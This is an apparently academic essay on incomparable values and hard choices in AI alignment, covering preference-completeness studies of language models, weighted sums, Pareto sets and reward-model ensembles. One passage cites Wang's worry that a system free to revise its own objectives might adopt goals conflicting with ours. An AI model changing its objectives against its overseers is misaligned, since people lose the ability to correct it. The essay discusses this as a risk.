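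In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the claim that rational people have complete preferences, which someone might use to defend forced choices. Gustafsson argues that incomplete preferences expose a person to money pumps, such as the losing cycle of swaps between law and music. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that Petersen has formulated a rule for choosing over time that protects such a person.

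On the view they favour, preferences need only be *coherently extendible*, meaning that at least one complete and coherent ranking agrees with every preference the person has. Someone who prefers improved law to law, and has no preference between either and music, meets this condition, because any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives such a ranking. A reward model represents her as having just one of these rankings.

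Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role rather than human preferences in general. A careers adviser, for example, might be expected to explain what law and music each offer without saying which is better. This would avoid some invented preferences, but a role's norms can also conflict.

### Are language models' own preferences complete?

Researchers have also fitted value functions to the choices of language models. "Preference" here describes a pattern in a model's answers, whatever produces it.

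Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to compare pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and fitted a Thurstonian model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses normally distributed noise.

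Larger models chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as emerging completeness. Preference cycles also became rarer, occurring in fewer than 1% of sampled trios in the largest models.

For certain pairs, some models picked "A" whichever outcome was labelled "A". Mazeika and colleagues consider this a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over the two orders improved the fit. But averaging gives a 50-50 split whether a model is indifferent or has no ranking. A small-improvement test could help distinguish the two, since an indifferent model should choose whichever outcome is slightly improved.

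*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on the effect of forcing an answer. The researchers asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. When the neutral answers were left out, the resulting rankings matched the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas more closely. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

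Forced answers therefore produced part of the apparent completeness. They guaranteed an answer for every pair and probably hid many neutral answers. They didn't guarantee decisiveness or prevent cycles, since a model could have answered at random. Mahajan and colleagues' figures may overstate how incomplete the preferences are. "Depends" is a sensible reply to a question about truthfulness and privacy that mentions no situation, and a model that gives this reply might still rank the two in a specific situation.

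The word "completeness" can mislead here too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on investment choices and measured completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered. A model that chose between "A" and "B" at random would get a perfect score, so this measures whether a model follows instructions, not whether it can rank the options.

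### Do the answers fit a single ranking?

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on 50 items in each of four domains. In nearly all cases they rejected the hypothesis that the answers came from a single ranking plus independent noise. For example, one model would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

Their test relies on a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The judges' choices about careers violate this condition. Improved law beats law 95% of the time and law ties with music, so improved law should beat music at least 95% of the time. But Chawla and colleagues measure violations only after ordering the options by their average share of wins.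 That order puts music between the two legal careers, so their measure doesn't count the violation. A low score on it therefore wouldn't rule out incomparability.

A high score doesn't establish incomparability either. One model scored an effective 4.86 rankings on the populations of US cities, although cities have only one correct order by population. Another scored 4.48 on the half-lives of isotopes. The method is less reliable above four rankings. Models that don't know the facts can evidently produce the same kind of inconsistency.

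Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of the violations. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking when the model had to choose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time, and eight did when it had to do so at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the violations changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 cases.

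Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues combined all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, but for at least three of those four, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, which could create some coherence in the same way. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities from the first word-piece of each answer, before any written reasoning, so models that reason first might be more consistent.

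Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* on seven newer models and found a much better fit. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used in the fitting. About 11% of the pairs could still have no ranking at all, if the utilities predicted every choice correctly for pairs that have a ranking and did no better than chance for pairs that don't.

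Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer chose the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Telling the models directly to try harder improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so they were capable of doing better.

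Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But answering these questions still required a choice. The fitted utilities predict such choices fairly well, and Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reason not to assume they predict anything else.

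## How should an AI system's trade-offs be specified and judged?

Developers can specify a system's trade-offs directly instead of learning them from people's choices, usually in one of two ways. One is to score each option on every objective, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The system then picks the option with the highest total. The other is to keep the objectives separate and discard an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The remaining options form the *Pareto set*.

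A weighted sum gives each option a total, so whatever the weights, it either ranks two options or ties them and can never show that they are incomparable. In the career model, a weight of 0.55 on security gives law 6.75 and music 6.35, so law ranks higher. The philosopher Kangyu Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that if a weighted sum really could settle a choice, the choice was never hard.

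The Pareto set contains both law and music, but we can learn very little from it about how they compare. Law is better on security and music on fulfilment, so both careers belong to the set however much security counts. If the only correct weight on security is 0.5, they are equally good. If it is 0.3, music is clearly better, by 7.1 to 5.5. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is correct, they are incommensurable.

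The set can even include an option that nobody should want. Suppose a compromise career scores 6.5 for security and 5.5 for fulfilment. It offers more fulfilment than law and more security than music, so it stays in the set. But law and music both have higher totals than the compromise at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

A weighted sum uses a single weighting of security and fulfilment, while a Pareto set in effect uses every possible weighting, including those that give no weight to one of them.

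| Weights on security | Law and music | Law and the compromise | Law and improved law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 only | law is ahead | law is ahead | improved law is ahead |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | no ranking | law is ahead | improved law is ahead |
| 0 to 1 | no ranking | no ranking | improved law is ahead |

Only the middle row separates the hard comparison from the two easy ones, and neither of the usual designs produces it.

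### A car and a liver

Wang gives the planning software of a self-driving car as an example of a weighted sum. At every moment the software scores several possible paths on a combination of safety, comfort, progress, energy use and how well the car keeps to the centre of its lane, then selects the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios and adjusting them until the car drives reliably. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear how much risk.

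Wang's other example is the allocation of livers from dead donors, which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated using American registry data. Sending a liver further can help a sicker patient and reduce differences between regions, but the longer journey can damage the organ. One of the rules they tested ranks patients across the country by this score:

priority = medical urgency − (penalty per mile × distance from the donor hospital)

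Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 100 miles away, and another has an urgency of 38 and is 500 miles away. With a penalty of 0.005 per mile, the more distant patient gets the liver by 35.5 to 34.5, but with a penalty of 0.01, the nearer patient gets it by 34 to 33.

Bertsimas and colleagues compared hundreds of such rules by total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. They discarded any rule that another beat on these measures, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The liver case therefore uses both designs, with a formula to rank the patients and a Pareto set to narrow down the formulas. Once policymakers choose a rule, no allocation looks hard, although choosing the rule may have been as hard as choosing between law and music.

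### Goodman's limit on objective functions

Machine learning usually needs an *objective function*, which turns each result into a single number for the system to raise or lower. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Chang's theory of parity limits what such a function can capture. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, and parity is a fourth relation, so single numbers cannot represent options on a par. Goodman infers that, for hard choices, we should reject the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward.

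The argument counts against assigning each option a single number, and it would apply equally if hard options were incomparable instead of on a par. But it doesn't show that hard choices can't be represented mathematically. Two scores for each career and a range of weights can represent a case where improved law ranks above law while music is unranked against both.

Goodman also criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should start out uncertain about human values and learn them by observing people's choices. If people create some of their reasons by committing themselves, as Chang thinks, there may be no complete set of values to learn before they choose. As evidence, Goodman cites psychological research in which people's preferences between the same options changed depending on how they were asked, for example when they had to name a price instead of choosing.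 This suggests that people work out some preferences on the spot. It is weaker evidence for parity, because people with settled values could also make mistakes that depend on how the question is asked.

Goodman's main example is software that recommends job applicants and has to treat men and women fairly. Computer scientists have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three attractive conditions are generally incompatible. If the software gives each applicant a probability of being suitable, the conditions are roughly these:

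- The probabilities are accurate for each sex, so that 70% of the women who score 70% are suitable, and 70% of the men.
- Suitable women and suitable men have the same average score, x.
- Unsuitable women and unsuitable men have the same average score, y.

Let p be the proportion of women who are suitable. The first condition requires women's average score to be p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. If the software isn't perfect, we can rearrange this as y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The same equation holds for men, with the same x and y, so the proportion of suitable men must also be p. Therefore, if suitable applicants are more common in one group, imperfect software must violate at least one condition.

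Goodman concludes that some conceptions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. But the proof shows only that we can't have everything we want. That is also true when we choose between law and music, and one of two such options can still be better. Goodman adds that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that reasonable people can dispute it without any argument settling the matter, but such a dispute might still have a right answer.

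### Values as inputs, people in hard choices

Chang thinks designers could build AI systems that recognise hard choices. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang criticised two assumptions behind current designs. One is that a system can achieve something valuable by pursuing a measurable substitute. For example, hiring software that looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff may mark people down for being unlike those staff. The other assumption is that of any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

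Chang's alternative has three parts. Systems should process facts about value, such as how reliable an applicant is, instead of stand-ins for them. Developers should build separate, smaller systems, divided by the evaluative problem they address rather than by practical task. When options are on a par, a person should decide.

Even someone who rejects parity has a reason to accept the first part. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, point out that differences in value don't follow measurable differences in any simple way. A person's tenth car adds much less to their life than the first, and two essays of different quality may both deserve a B. Somebody still has to judge how reliable each applicant is, and that judgement may be biased. The career model avoids this difficulty by starting with scores for security and fulfilment, with no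 account of how to derive them from salaries and working hours.

Human decisions could change a system's weights. Suppose a system uses every weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6. It finds no ranking of law and music, so it asks the person who has to choose. If she commits herself to security, the system could keep only the weights above 0.5, at which law is ahead. But if she merely drifts into law, there is no reason to change the range. Chang also insists that a system would no longer match people's values if it acted on a prediction of their commitments, even a correct one, before they had made them.

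Chang and her colleagues have begun to build such systems. In *The Parity Model*, Oxford's Faculty of Law describes a one-year, publicly funded project that uses simplified "toy" models. One strand concerns recruitment software that flags hard choices for a hiring committee, whose answer then changes how the software ranks later applicants. The team is also building a prototype app that uses a language model to help people identify hard choices in their own lives and consider what they could commit to. Goodman is leading a related early-stage project for senior military commanders. The Faculty reports no test results, so its account doesn't show whether the proposal works.

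In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview, the student newspaper Cherwell raised the objection that a system that forces a ranking will go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such a system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of their choices need be bad, but the child loses the chance to shape her own life. This is a good reason not to let software choose people's careers. It applies less clearly to choosing a car's path or allocating a liver, where nobody is deciding what kind of person to become.

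### Identifying a hard choice and resolving it

Wang agrees with Goodman and Chang that current AI systems can't deal with hard choices, but finds their arguments too loose. Chang doesn't specify which systems she means. A language model can describe a choice as hard and explain what favours each side, though Wang doubts that it is really choosing, since it has no stake in whether, for example, somebody goes to Lisbon or Barcelona. Traditional software never recognised hard choices either, and people accepted it, so Chang needs to explain why AI must do better. Asking a person to decide also defeats the purpose of some systems, and a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

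Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, while no AI system responds to reasons. This matters less than it may seem. A smoke alarm doesn't respond to reasons either, but it can still alert people when they have a reason to leave.

One of the two problems Wang distinguishes, the *identification problem*, is that current systems can't tell incommensurable options from equal ones or from cases with a clear preference. Wang imagines ethicists who agree completely about which values matter and are certain that no single set of weights is correct. A system with one set of weights wouldn't match these experts' views, even though they have no disagreement or uncertainty to resolve. This is a more convincing objection than Wang's suggestion that people will distrust a system that treats no choice as hard, since people trust many such machines.

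The *resolution problem* would remain even if a system could identify hard choices. Any system can pick an option at random, but for Wang, resolving a choice means forming a preference by deliberating, which may require a person to change their aims. Wang thinks no current system can revise its own objectives as people can, because designers still set the higher-level rules by which the objectives change.

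It is far from obvious that we should want systems to have this ability. Wang mentions that a system free to change its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, that its decisions might be harder to explain, and that some trade-offs may be for people alone to make. In its favour, Wang suggests that if we ever hold AI systems accountable for hard choices, they will need to do more than pick at random. Wang admits that this is a big "if", and for now it seems a weak reason to take the risk.

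### An ensemble of weightings

Wang's tentative solution to the identification problem is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights. It builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of permissible rankings, and each reward model stands for one permissible way of making the trade-off. The system then follows a rule of unanimity:

- If all the models favour the same option, the system prefers it.
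- If they all give the options equal scores, the system is indifferent.
- If they favour different options, the system reports a hard choice.

With models at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the choice between law and music is hard. It is still hard after law is slightly improved, because the first model ranks music above improved law and the other two do the reverse. But all three rank improved law above law, so the ensemble reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument, which a weighted sum can't do. A Pareto set, which compares the careers objective by objective, gives the same pattern, but it also leaves law and the compromise career unranked, although all three models rank law higher.

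In a simple case, an ensemble need not be slower or more expensive than a single model, although Wang expects it to be. The gap between two careers' totals changes linearly with the weight on security, so a career that is ahead at both 0.4 and 0.6 is ahead at every weight in between. Once the system has scores for security and fulfilment, it only needs to check the two ends of the range.

However, separately trained reward models may disagree because they had too little data, or because the options are unlike anything in it, rather than because the options are incommensurable. If one model underestimates the security of a legal career and another overestimates it, they could disagree about whether law or music is the better choice even if both give security the same weight. Conversely, models trained on the same bad data may all agree and be wrong.

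Developers could check for this by training several copies of the model for each weight. If copies with the same weight disagree, the cause is poor training, and better data should reduce the disagreement. If copies with the same weight agree but models with different weights don't, the cause is the trade-off itself, and more data about the careers won't help. This test works only if the developers fix the weights in advance, because if the models learn their weights from people's choices, a difference in weights may itself be a training error.

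Another defect of the rule for equality is that the ensemble would report almost every pair of different but equally good options as a hard choice. Two careers can have the same total at two different weights only if they have the same scores for both security and fulfilment. For example, careers that score (9, 4) and (4, 9) tie at 0.5, but the first is ahead at 0.6 and the second at 0.4. Chang's example of coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate, which a person may enjoy equally, would also count as hard. This matters little to someone who thinks exact ties between very different things hardly ever occur. Designers who want to avoid the problem could count small differences as ties, but the system might then treat a small real improvement as no improvement.

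Wang's rules also omit the case in which some models have a tie and all the others favour the same option. Designers also have to choose the range of weights. If the range is too narrow, the ensemble behaves like a weighted sum, and if it is too wide, the ensemble behaves like a Pareto set. Wang assumes that no single weight within the range is correct. Someone who believes that there is a correct weight, but that nobody knows it, could run the same ensemble and interpret disagreement among its models as ignorance.

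### Does parity need a new kind of data?

Laitinen and Sahlgren think parity would be a problem for machines. They argue that because parity isn't transitive, developers couldn't derive it from facts about single options. Developers would need data about pairs, as they would to represent who loves whom, and there are far more pairs than options. But the ensemble doesn't need data about pairs. It scores each career separately and still leaves music unranked against both law and improved law. Laitinen and Sahlgren would be right if parity involved something that scores and weights leave out, which Chang may well believe.

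They also doubt that anyone can make Chang's commitments on a robot's behalf, because a robot has no will of its own to commit. If its designers programme it always to choose law over music, it won't recognise that choice as hard, and it may still face a hard choice between law and an improved version of music. This happens in the career model, where an improved music career that scores (5.4, 8.4) ties with law at a weight of 0.55, so keeping only the weights above 0.5 leaves those two unranked. But narrowing the range of weights never creates a new hard choice, so Laitinen and Sahlgren's claim that commitments create new hard cases holds only if a commitment can add weights as well as remove them.

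A person could make each decision by remote control, but the robot would then be less autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren end with a simpler suggestion, that a robot might treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and flip a coin. Chang would object if the choice concerned a child's future, but a coin seems adequate for a delivery robot choosing between two routes.

In a forum post about his 2025 article *Apples and Oranges*, Allan McCay suggests that incommensurable values may slow the automation of legal work, where people have to trade justice against efficiency. He says a system that excelled at other tasks but couldn't rationally resolve such conflicts would be only "super-ish". Failing to resolve a conflict would show a limit in the system's intelligence if one option were better, but not if neither were.

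McCay also wants a test of how well models handle such choices, and repeats the idea in a 2026 post that calls for *an incommensurability benchmark*. Writing an answer key would be difficult because philosophers disagree about whether any options are incommensurable. A benchmark could instead check whether a system ranks an improved law career above the original, ranks a successful career above a failed one, and doesn't let a trivial bonus settle a choice it has just called hard. Passing would show that the system handles these comparisons consistently, not that it is right about which choices are hard.

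### Selecting from the Pareto set

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that a Pareto set only postpones the problem, because a system must eventually select one option from it. To do so, the system must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks that a weighting brings back the common scale that the values lack, that an arbitrary choice gives up the claim to follow human values, and that asking people about every decision takes too much of their time.

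He bases this on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. That doesn't imply that every pair of options in a Pareto set is incomparable. The compromise career is in the set, but a system can reject it without choosing a particular weight, because it loses at every admissible weight.

A system can also choose arbitrarily between the remaining careers without abandoning human values. Under maximisation, a person may choose either law or music, so a system that picks one of them at random makes a choice she could permissibly make herself. The objection that arbitrary choice abandons human values is stronger against a system that picks at random from the whole Pareto set, because it might pick the compromise.

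A system doesn't always have to ask people about every decision. Policymakers can choose the distance penalty for livers once and apply it to thousands of patients, without having to believe that it is the only correct one. A fixed rule also treats similar patients alike, and it prevents a series of swaps that ends in a worse option, which a system might make if it chose afresh each time between law, music and improved law.

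Spizzirri considers a related proposal to specify how to settle conflicts between values instead of the values themselves. He replies that rules for settling conflicts express values too, so the same problem returns. That is right if the rule has to be uniquely correct, but a vote can give policymakers the authority to use a rule without showing that no other rule was acceptable. Spizzirri also warns, more generally, that any fixed specification becomes outdated as AI changes the world around it. This applies to a rule adopted by vote too, so policymakers would have to review the distance penalty as transport and medicine improve.

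### Choosing A without claiming that A is better

If a person may choose either career, a system that picks law hasn't made a mistake unless it also falsely reports that law is better. Choosing an option is easy to confuse with judging it better, because a weighted sum produces the choice and a ranking in the same step. An adviser that prints "law 6.75, music 6.35" gives the impression that it has found the better career, when its designers may have picked a weight of 0.55 only because the formula required a number. They could let the system use that weight to choose, and label the result as a selection rather than a judgement that law is better.

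Some mistakes are mistakes under any theory of incomparability. The scores may be wrong, the designers may have left out an objective, or the system may choose the original legal career when the improved one is available. Designers who don't know which account of truth is correct can have the system report how the ranking depends on the weights, which all the accounts accept. Given these scores, law ranks above music if security gets more than half the weight, and below it if security gets less.

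A designer who accepts a particular account can have the system report more than that. The table assumes that the scores are accurate and the options are law and music.

| Status of "law is better than music" | What the system should report | May it choose? | How its trade-off could be mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, because the careers are incomparable | Neither is better, and they are not equally good. | Either, under maximisation. On Chang's comparativism, nothing justifies either choice. | It ranks one career above the other, or relies on a weight that isn't admissible. |
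| Indeterminate, so neither true nor false | Which is better depends on how we make "better" precise. | Either, if we may settle indeterminate questions as we like. | It presents one acceptable weight as the only one. It would also be wrong to report that the careers are incommensurable. |
| True or false, but unknown | An estimate, with the uncertainty about the weight. | Yes, by a rule for acting under uncertainty, or it may ask for more information. | It uses the wrong weight and may choose the worse career, even if nobody ever finds out. |
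| False, because the careers are on a par | They are on a par. | Either is permissible, but Chang would have a person decide. | It ranks one career above the other, or treats its own pick as a person's commitment. |
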